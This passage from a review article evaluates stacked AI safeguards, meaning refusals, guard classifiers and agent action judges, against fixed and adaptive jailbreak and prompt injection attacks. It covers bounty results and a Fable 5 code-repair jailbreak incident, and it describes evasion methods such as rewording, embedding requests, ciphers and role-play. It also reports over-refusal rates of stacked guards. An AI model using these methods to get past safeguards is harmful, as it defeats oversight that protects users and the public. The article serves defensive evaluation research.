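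Wherever the individual layers' results left room for a difference, the stack let through more than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, and warn developers not to calculate a stack's protection from tests of its parts. The warning is sound, but interactions may explain only part of the gap. The prediction is also too low because it counts a goal only if several separate searches all succeed, and each search sometimes fails by chance. With no safeguard, a single run against Vicuna succeeds on 74% of goals, while two runs both succeed on 67%. This seven-point gap arises without any layers that could interact, and it is close to the gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs. The effect would be larger for six runs, so it could also explain much of the gap for the six-layer stack.

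The earlier version of the study found a gap in the other direction. Attacks on its six-layer stack were predicted to succeed 19% of the time, but none did, because the search never found a prompt that got past all six safeguards at once. The current version sets the thresholds on outside data, which made some filters more permissive. Under the new thresholds, attacks on the token-anomaly filter alone succeeded 64% of the time instead of 35%. The two results therefore concern different stacks, and the earlier result of zero also depended on how thorough one search was. Neither version supports a general rule about whether a stack does better or worse than predicted from its individual safeguards.

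The evidence that safeguards interact is much stronger for false refusals, where no search adds noise to the measurement. The researchers gave each safeguard 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful goals. Of these, 60% drew a refusal from at least one safeguard acting alone, while the full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The result was identical in all three runs. The likely cause is that the priming prompt changes the model's instructions while the aggregator changes the user's text, and together they produce refusals that neither produces alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

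### How reliable are the labels?

Every φ in the study depends on an automated grader, a language model that scores each answer against a rubric. Random grading errors make two safeguards look more different than they are. A grader that consistently misses one kind of harm makes them look more alike, because it gives every safeguard the same wrong label on the same goals.

The grader gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical texts, so the researchers had it grade every distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict. Two sets of majority labels for the same answers agreed with an average φ of 0.93. This limits how strongly any two safeguards could appear to agree, but it is well above 0.62, so the variation in the baseline comes mostly from the search.

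The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 came from the genetic search, where attacks succeeded most often. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered attack success rates by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards. The researchers sent the 240 answers to another company's grader, which judged 167 of them harmful.

One of the study's two authors also labelled 618 answers, deliberately including many difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The author and the grader agreed no more often than chance on answers where the grader's five votes were split, and 79% of the time on a random sample of the unanimous ones. The author called more answers harmful than the grader did, so the published success rates may be somewhat low. Using the author's labels instead of the grader's moves the baseline from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair without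 the guard model exceeds it. Label noise of this size can't explain a fall from 74% to 3%, though it could easily account for small differences between the other safeguards.

### How far the results reach

The study's main weakness as a guide to current systems is its models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which were small when released and are more than three years old. Four of the seven safeguards hardly affected the attacks on Vicuna. The study tests single prompts rather than conversations, and it includes no frontier model or commercial stack. Apart from Anthropic's comparison of its own probes and classifiers, developers have published little of this kind about the systems they sell.

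The study also doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. It varies refusals only by switching from Vicuna to Llama-2, which differ in other ways, and by adding the priming prompt. A cleaner experiment would train several versions of one model to refuse to different degrees, keep the classifiers fixed, and give every version the same prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed make a prediction that such an experiment could test. If safeguards fail together because they all protect the same model, training that model to refuse more deeply should lower the correlation between them. The average φ was lower on Llama-2 than on Vicuna (0.285 against 0.585), but the baseline on Llama-2 was also half that on Vicuna, so the comparison is inconclusive.

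### A second measurement, with rules and judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, from October 2026, measures prompt overlap in a different setting, where safeguards check an AI agent's actions, such as a command that would delete a database, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard is a list of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four are language models acting as judges. All five evaluated the same 560 harmful actions.

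Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would be missed by both, but 5.2% were. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

The study converts such figures into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln P(all miss) / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two equally good layers, *n* is 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge come to about 2. Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, overlapped with the others about as much as judges from a single company overlapped with each other.

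The good result for rules has limits. The test wasn't precise enough to show that rules and judges fail independently. For one of the four pairs of rules and a judge, the data fit anything from a moderate negative association to a strong positive one. On an outside set of risky shell commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions of a kind they weren't written for. Adding more rules cut the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

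As on Vicuna, difficulty explained part of the judges' overlap, but the estimated share ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how the study measured difficulty and defined a miss. The definition of a miss also affected the results for one judge, which often passed actions to a human instead of blocking them. That judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if passing them to a human counts as a catch, and 9.8% if only blocking counts. Its φ with the other judges was also clearly higher when only blocking counted.

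A chat model and a guard model are both language models, so the pairs of judges resemble refusals and classifiers more closely than the rules do. But all the judges had the same task, while a chat model also has to be helpful. Also, nobody in this test rewrote the actions to get past the safeguards.

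## Tests of whole pipelines against fixed and adaptive attackers

The same pipeline can stop every attack in one test and let most through in another, usually because the attacker in the second test adapts to the pipeline's layers.

### Adding guards against fixed attacks

In September 2026 Luo and Han published CASCADE, which they describe as the first systematic study of combined jailbreak defences. Their 15 defences are input classifiers, prompt modifications (such as a reminder to the model to behave responsibly) and exchange classifiers. In every test, the guarded model can also refuse on its own.

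To make the comparison fair, Luo and Han limit every attacker to single prompts and to seeing only the system's text. Attacks of the same type get the same number of tries per question, from 5 to 80, and a question counts as answered if any try works. Plain questions get as many tries as the jailbreaks, which shows how much of a jailbreak's success comes from repetition alone. Well-known jailbreaks that assign the model a persona did worse than plain questions against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers have since trained their models against them.

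Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and kept five, which they ran against Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with 100 harmful questions. They also dropped the defences that most reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The effect of combining the remaining guards is clearest in two of the five attacks. One embeds the harmful request in a series of harmless ones, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the request and place it inside another task. In the table, the input pair is PromptGuard 2 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and the exchange pair is Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The second column averages over all five attacks.

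| Defences added | Average cut in attack success | Embedded request (Vicuna / GPT-3.5) | Rewritten request (Vicuna / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Input pair | 82.3% | 19% / 21% | 48% / 50% |
| Exchange pair | 83.7% | 56% / 55% | 11% / 9% |
| Exchange pair and reminder | 83.7% | 56% / 48% | 11% / 15% |
| Both pairs | 94.6% | 20% / 16% | 4% / 4% |
| Both pairs and reminder | 96.7% | 9% / 6% | 7% / 8% |

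The two pairs perform about equally well on average, but they are weak against different attacks, so together they do better than either alone. Rewriting, like role-play, disguises the prompt but not the reply. The exchange pair does much worse against the embedded request, possibly because the reply also answers the harmless requests around it, so a smaller share of the reply is harmful. The input pair provides nearly all the protection against that attack.

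The reminder is the closest thing in this study to stronger refusals. On average it added nothing to the exchange pair, because it made some attacks less successful and others more so. It helped a little when both pairs were in place. Adding a fourth exchange classifier also helped only a little, raising the average reduction in attack success from 86.7% to 87.6%, and three prompt modifications together did worse than the best two.

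A guard that appears ineffective alone can still help when combined with another guard. With only PromptGuard 2 in place, the rewriting attack succeeded on 94% of questions against Vicuna, slightly more than with no guard. But adding PromptGuard 2 to WildGuard at the input stage cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 43% on Vicuna, and from 72% to 57% on GPT-3.5.

Repeated tries probably explain this. Suppose a guard blocks a third of an attacker's prompts at random. If half of all tries would succeed without the guard, 20 tries will almost certainly include a success even with it. But if another layer has already reduced the chance per try to 3%, the guard lowers it to 2%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 tries falls from 46% to 33%. So testing guards one at a time, with many tries each, can hide how much a weak guard would add to a strong one.

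Luo and Han measured false refusals on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without guards, neither model refused any. With both pairs in place, the systems refused 8.0% and 7.2%, respectively. Both rates are far below the 83% that the seven-safeguard stack around Vicuna refused in a similar test, and they should be lower on ordinary traffic because these prompts are deliberately difficult. A lighter combination of PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard, both reading only prompts, refused just 1.2%, but it let the rewriting attack succeed on 21.5% of questions against GPT-5.4-mini and 57% against Gemini, compared with 0% and 6% for both pairs.

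Differences of a few percentage points in this study are weak evidence. The input pair alone stopped two attacks completely, but those attacks succeeded on 1% to 3% of questions after Luo and Han added the exchange pair. Adding a layer that can only block can't make an attack succeed more often if everything else stays the same. The study also leaves out the strongest commercial models, because the attacks hardly ever worked on them in pilot runs.

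A more basic limit is that Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on models without added defences. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at specific defences. One of the five attacks, called "Adaptive", is a fixed template in this study. The rewriting attack can produce new wordings, but it wasn't designed to get past a guard.

An earlier study, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has the same limit. It ran published jailbreaks through filters before and after the model. Nearly every type of attack could be detected by at least one filter, and the study concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. For example, one rewriting attack got harmful answers from the open model Mistral-7B 94% of the time without a filter, but only 9% of its attempts got past Llama Guard's checks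 on both the prompt and the reply.

But catching an attack with "at least one filter" is easier in a study than in a product, because a developer has to choose filters before knowing which attack will come. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that encrypts the request got past OpenAI's moderation service 76% of the time, PromptGuard 0% of the time, and GradSafe, which inspects a model's gradients, 100% of the time. Xin and colleagues also found that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through.

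### A pipeline that scored zero

The research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute built an open-source pipeline to test whether such low rates would hold against an attacker who knew about the layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They required every classifier to be smaller than the guarded model, as is usual in commercial services. The output classifier read only the reply, so a prompt that fooled the input classifier couldn't also directly fool the output classifier.

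The researchers compared several classifiers and set the thresholds so that every version of the pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries. They call this rate "impractically high" for most uses, and it favours the defence.

The tests used two sets of harmful questions. StrongREJECT covers a wide range of subjects, and many of its questions also have legitimate uses. ClearHarm contains only questions that a model can't answer without giving information that could cause severe harm. A language model graded the answers, and only those with the highest harm score counted as successful attacks.

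The researchers tested the pipelines with three standard attacks. One makes random changes to the prompt, another rewrites it and puts it in a template, and the third uses persuasion. Each attack had several tries per question (40 for persuasion). Many of the pipelines built from existing guard models did poorly, even against these attacks. The best classifier was Gemma 2, an ordinary language model given a few examples in its instructions but no special training. It did better than ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google fine-tuned from the same base model.

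When Gemma 2 checked both prompts and replies, none of the three attacks succeeded on ClearHarm. Persuasion still worked on some StrongREJECT questions, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to those questions having legitimate uses.

An attack designed for the pipeline reached 71% on ClearHarm, or 33% when developed without access to it.

The 71% is the best result from four versions of the attack, whose results varied considerably. For the attack that reached 33%, the researchers saved time by using some access to the target's separate layers to choose the most promising candidates, although they argue that an attacker could manage without that access. They also say that this second attack wouldn't work against classifiers that score a reply while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's do.

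The layers still gave partial protection, since even the best version of the attack succeeded less often against the full pipeline than persuasion did against Qwen3-14B alone. The researchers also found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components, but they measured the 71% success rate on their own pipeline, so it isn't an estimate for either product.

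### Published defences under adaptive attack

A larger study suggests that this pipeline was not unusually fragile. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

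Only two of the 12 results concern jailbreaks in the sense used here, and both defences work through the model rather than a classifier. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to discourage harmful answers, and adaptive attacks beat it 96% to 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers changes the model through further training, and an adaptive attack beat it every time. RPO offered little protection for adaptive attacks to remove, since it also did badly against the fixed attacks in CASCADE, where it cut attack success by an average of only 2.2%.

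The other ten defences mainly target *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Four of the ten are filters. The automated attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, which a filter can't block without also blocking legitimate instructions.

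This is weaker evidence about harm classifiers than the headline suggests, partly because whether an instruction to delete a file is malicious depends on who gave it, while a recipe for a nerve agent is harmful whoever asks. Three of the four filters were also small classifiers built on a much older and simpler type of language model than current guard models. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more filters doesn't solve the problem and that their attacks worked even against combined guardrails. But they evaluated the 12 defences separately, so their published success rates don't show how much combining them would have helped.

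The researchers also ran a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to trick AI agents in 40 challenges. Collectively, the participants beat every challenge. On a subset used to compare the automated search with the humans, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, collectively, 100%. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

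Later studies support the criticism of fixed tests, but some report defences that held:

- *AttriGuard* (2026) adapts the attack from Nasr and colleagues and finds that several earlier defences against prompt injection do much worse under it. Its own defence, which checks what caused an AI agent to take an action, let through 6.56% of attacks on one model and 9.84% on another. Raising the budget from 200 to 500 tries per case didn't increase its failures.
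- In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.
- *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for newer defences that control an agent's actions. It describes the question of whether they would hold against a strong adaptive attacker as still open.

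The filter's result is encouraging for using a separate layer after the model, but its task was much easier than a harm classifier's. Software can search a reply for a known secret, whereas harmful advice can take countless forms. *AttriGuard* tests its own defence, as did the papers that reported the near-zero rates Nasr and colleagues overturned. Neither the filter study nor *AttriGuard* tests refusals together with harm classifiers, so neither replicates or rebuts the FAR.AI result.

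### Why fixed and adaptive results differ

A jailbreak developed against a model alone only has to overcome the model's refusals. If it fails when a developer adds a classifier, the classifier may be strong, or the jailbreak may have done nothing to evade it. McKenzie and colleagues give this reason for designing a new attack in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025). Their pipeline had completely stopped three existing attacks on ClearHarm, but that didn't show it would stop an attacker who took all its layers into account.

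The same pipeline can have a measured attack success rate of zero against fixed attacks and a high one against adaptive attacks, and both measurements can be correct. Suppose that one in a thousand prompts that get past a model's refusals also gets past the classifier. A fixed set of 100 prompts that get past the refusals has a 90% chance of containing none that also gets past the classifier. An attacker who tries a thousand such prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does, even without learning from the failures. An attacker who does learn from them will usually need fewer tries, and may be able to reuse whatever worked.

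If testers choose prompts only because they beat the model's refusals, the classifier may catch nearly all of them, and the two layers will seem to have different weaknesses. But an attacker who searches for prompts that beat both layers may still find many. A high success rate under adaptive attack doesn't prove that the layers share a weakness either, since one attack can exploit a different weakness in each layer.

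Published figures may also differ because researchers counted successes differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks using less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when a keyword search graded the replies, but 2.7% when a language model did. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two other attacks. The FAR.AI figures mostly avoid this problem because the 0% and the 71% come from the same pipeline, questions and grading standard. Comparing the 71% with a rate from CASCADE would be much less reliable, since the two studies used different graders and definitions of success.

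### How much help the attacker gets

Developers can reply that adaptive tests give attackers advantages that real attackers may lack. In the FAR.AI test, the attacker could see which layer had blocked each failed attempt, and the 71% result depends on that information. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could measure how close it was to passing. A commercial service can hide both kinds of feedback. It can also restrict or ban accounts that keep sending suspicious prompts, which doesn't happen in tests on the researchers' own computers.

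Developing the 71% attack took 507 hours (about three weeks) on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Many people who might misuse a chatbot wouldn't make that effort, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. For that group, the results against fixed attacks may be the better guide.

The reply is weaker against a determined attacker. A small company could easily afford three weeks on one chip, and the 33% attack took only 15 hours. That attack also needed far fewer queries to the target, so monitoring would be less likely to detect it. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of chips, because an attacker can buy the computing time.

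They also point out that the human participants beat the defences with limited information about them. The test still only partly matches real conditions, because the participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions while it worked, and hundreds of them were competing for prizes. A lone attacker would have fewer ideas and often less feedback.

Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. Their success rates show that working attacks exist, but not how many people could find one or how long that would take. How many people could find one may matter less for a universal jailbreak, because one person can find it and share it.

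## What red-teaming and bounty programmes show

Developers also pay for *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and run *bounty programmes*, which pay testers for each weakness they report. These testers face refusals and classifiers together and can adapt to both, so every harmful answer they get means both have failed.

### Anthropic's 2025 tests

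Anthropic ran its first large bounty on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers through HackerOne, which manages such programmes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. The testers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. It paid $95,000 in total.

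None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic usually says participants spent over 3,000 hours, the low end of its estimate. The central figure is 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on participants' own accounts of their time and may be too high.

The prototype was too restrictive to deploy as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Its result shows what classifiers can do when false refusals hardly matter.

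Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. In Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, such variation in difficulty makes separately built programs fail together. But the counts are for the whole system, so they don't show whether the same questions were hard for both layers.

In the best reports, testers mostly reworded a question until it looked harmless, or elicited very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the testers mainly exploited the grading instead of the safeguards. That is fair for the long answers, which were probably less useful than their scores suggest, but less convincing for the reworded questions, since making a harmful request look harmless is an ordinary way to jailbreak a model. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the request openly harmful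 and still work on models without classifiers.

One report seemed to have answered everything, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Comparing the layers' verdicts would not reveal this kind of failure, because the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much a partly successful attacker would gain. They imagined a project in which every step must succeed, and assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with an unprotected model. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they gave an attacker facing the protected model a 60% chance of a full answer at each step. Otherwise the attacker gets a half-detailed answer, which works half the time. Each step then succeeds 77% of the time, and the chance of completing 50 steps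 is about two in a million, compared with about 8% for the unprotected model.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is as doubtful as the same assumption about layers. Someone whose jailbreak works at one step is more likely to succeed at the next, and anyone who gets a bad answer can ask again. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, cheaper classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. All the prompts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic had first removed any that failed even on a model without safety training. It chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak data within a limit on false refusals, which may slightly overstate how well the classifiers work. No single way of transforming a question worked for all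 ten. In a further 1.17% of attempts, the output classifier cut the reply off only after the user would have received something harmful.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. Anthropic announced the first prizes on the third day and paid the four $55,000 in total.

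The successful strategies included role-play, replacing sensitive words with innocent ones, and using ciphers to get past the output classifier. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. It also points out that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, but could patch them in a product. Both points are reasonable, but the demonstration still proved that a universal jailbreak existed. The earlier bounty's failure to find one could not have ruled that out.

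### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four later systems. They count a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack gets harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Classifier system | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
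| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Cascade with activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the last system as the most robust of the four. The intervals in the last column are not theirs. They follow from the published counts if testers find vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate per query. The count then has a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of finding *k* vulnerabilities when the expected number is λ is

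P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!.

The exact 95% interval contains every λ reasonably compatible with the observed count. At its lower end, there is a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many vulnerabilities as the testers did, and at its upper end, a 2.5% chance of finding no more than they did. For the last system, the chance of finding at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which falls to 2.5% when λ is 5.57. Over 198,000 queries, that would be 28 vulnerabilities per million queries, 1.5 times the rate measured for the first system.

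The newer system's rate is not clearly lower than the first system's. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would happen about 15% of the time. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, testers would have had to send about 360,000 queries and still find only one vulnerability.

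Pooling the three later systems, which all use exchange classifiers, gives stronger evidence of some improvement. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about 4.5% of the time. There is hardly any evidence that the last system is more robust than the two before it, but it is far cheaper to run, so matching their robustness would be a good result.

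Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and one good idea may lead to several vulnerabilities. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The better guidance should have helped testers find more vulnerabilities, but the lower pay for partial success may have led them to report fewer.

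The testers may also have improved with practice on earlier systems. When an invite-only bounty ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved its participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bounty program* (2025). The number of queries is also an estimate. To leave out people who were using the free access for something else, Anthropic counts only users whose queries its classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

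The time it took to find vulnerabilities is also inconclusive. Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions, and these took 27 hours on average to find. The only attack that did so on the second system took 100 hours. The high-risk vulnerabilities in the third took 33 hours on average, and the single one in the fourth took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that the fourth system's minimum of 30 hours is the longest of the four. But the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if both systems are equally hard to break. These times also leave out the hours spent by testers who found nothing. In total, testers spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth system to find its one high-risk vulnerability.

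The bounty also missed some attacks. No participant got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They thank the UK government's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't say who found the jailbreaks. The number of jailbreaks a bounty finds is therefore a lower limit on the number that exist, and it depends on who takes part and what tools they use.

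### Whether classifiers do most of the work

The four systems guarded three different models, so a lower rate could come from better refusals instead of better classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters much because, they say, the 2025 paper showed that classifier robustness is the "primary determinant" of the whole system's robustness.

That paper does contain a test of the layers. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the queries from the first bounty and ran them through several versions of the system:

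| Version of the system | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. The claim is therefore right by a wide margin for that system and those prompts.

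The claim is harder to extend to the 2026 comparison. The testers had written these prompts against the full system, and many had already reworded their questions until they looked harmless, which left the model little to refuse. Sharma and colleagues think this rewording also explains why even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The test also used only one guarded model, a Claude model whose refusals added little, and the same may not be true of Opus 4.

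The prototype's false refusals are another problem, because a classifier that blocks 44% of ordinary traffic will naturally dominate a stack. Sharma and colleagues partly address this with an improved version, which did even better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. But the testers had never attacked that version, so the prompts had not been adapted to it. The assumption in the footnote is reasonable for Anthropic's systems in 2025, but showing that it still holds for models with stronger refusals would require a new test of each layer.

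### The same attacks on four companies' models

Anthropic's series compares the company's systems only with each other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually measure a model's safeguards against its predecessor's, which doesn't show how they compare with competitors' safeguards.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' models in July 2026. It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. Each model faced 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had helped to design, on subjects from biological weapons to cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

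| Model | Found by random combination | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. It also matters to anyone relying on one company's safeguards, because an attacker can switch to another model when one refuses.

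The zero results are weaker evidence. Finding no successes in 1,500 attacks is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 400 for attacks of this kind, and the attacks all recombine known techniques. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum that a good model should meet. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero, to help with cyberattacks. Similarly, Anthropic's third system held up in one programme, but experts outside that programme succeeded.

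The results also don't show why two of the models resisted the attacks. Their refusals may be stronger, their classifiers may be stronger, or their refusals and classifiers may fail under different attacks. Any of these would produce the same published counts.

### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

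The reason was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reportedly found (Washington Examiner, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, examined the finding. According to her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers collected open-source code with known security flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

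Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day as the order, that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards before release with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new model.

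Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), divides jailbreaks by what they unlock. The classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A *minor* jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin or ambiguous ones near it. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

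If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, but the safeguards still failed to stop something they were meant to stop. In its published list of what the classifiers cover, Anthropic classes fixing simple flaws as harmless and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The repairs therefore followed the company's rules, but the demonstration of an exploit seems to have broken them.

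The case also shows a limit of the earlier red-teaming. Testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, yet a narrow one became public within days of release. These results can both be correct, because a system can resist every broad attack and still answer one kind of request that looks like everyday work. Requests to fix code are hard for either the model or the classifier to stop, because programmers make them all the time and the wording alone doesn't show how someone will use the repaired code.

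Moussouris and other critics objected to the government's reaction more than to Anthropic's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Willison called the episode absurd because coding models are meant to fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they concern high-risk subjects.

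Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure was measured against one fixed attack, not against an attacker who adapts. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system sends that request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The block therefore protects mainly against what Fable 5 could do that Opus 4.8 couldn't, which fits Anthropic's stated aim of withholding only unusual capabilities.

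### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the dispute over Fable 5 was about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, another hacker claimed to have broken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Jailbreaks had no shared severity scale like the one used for ordinary software flaws.

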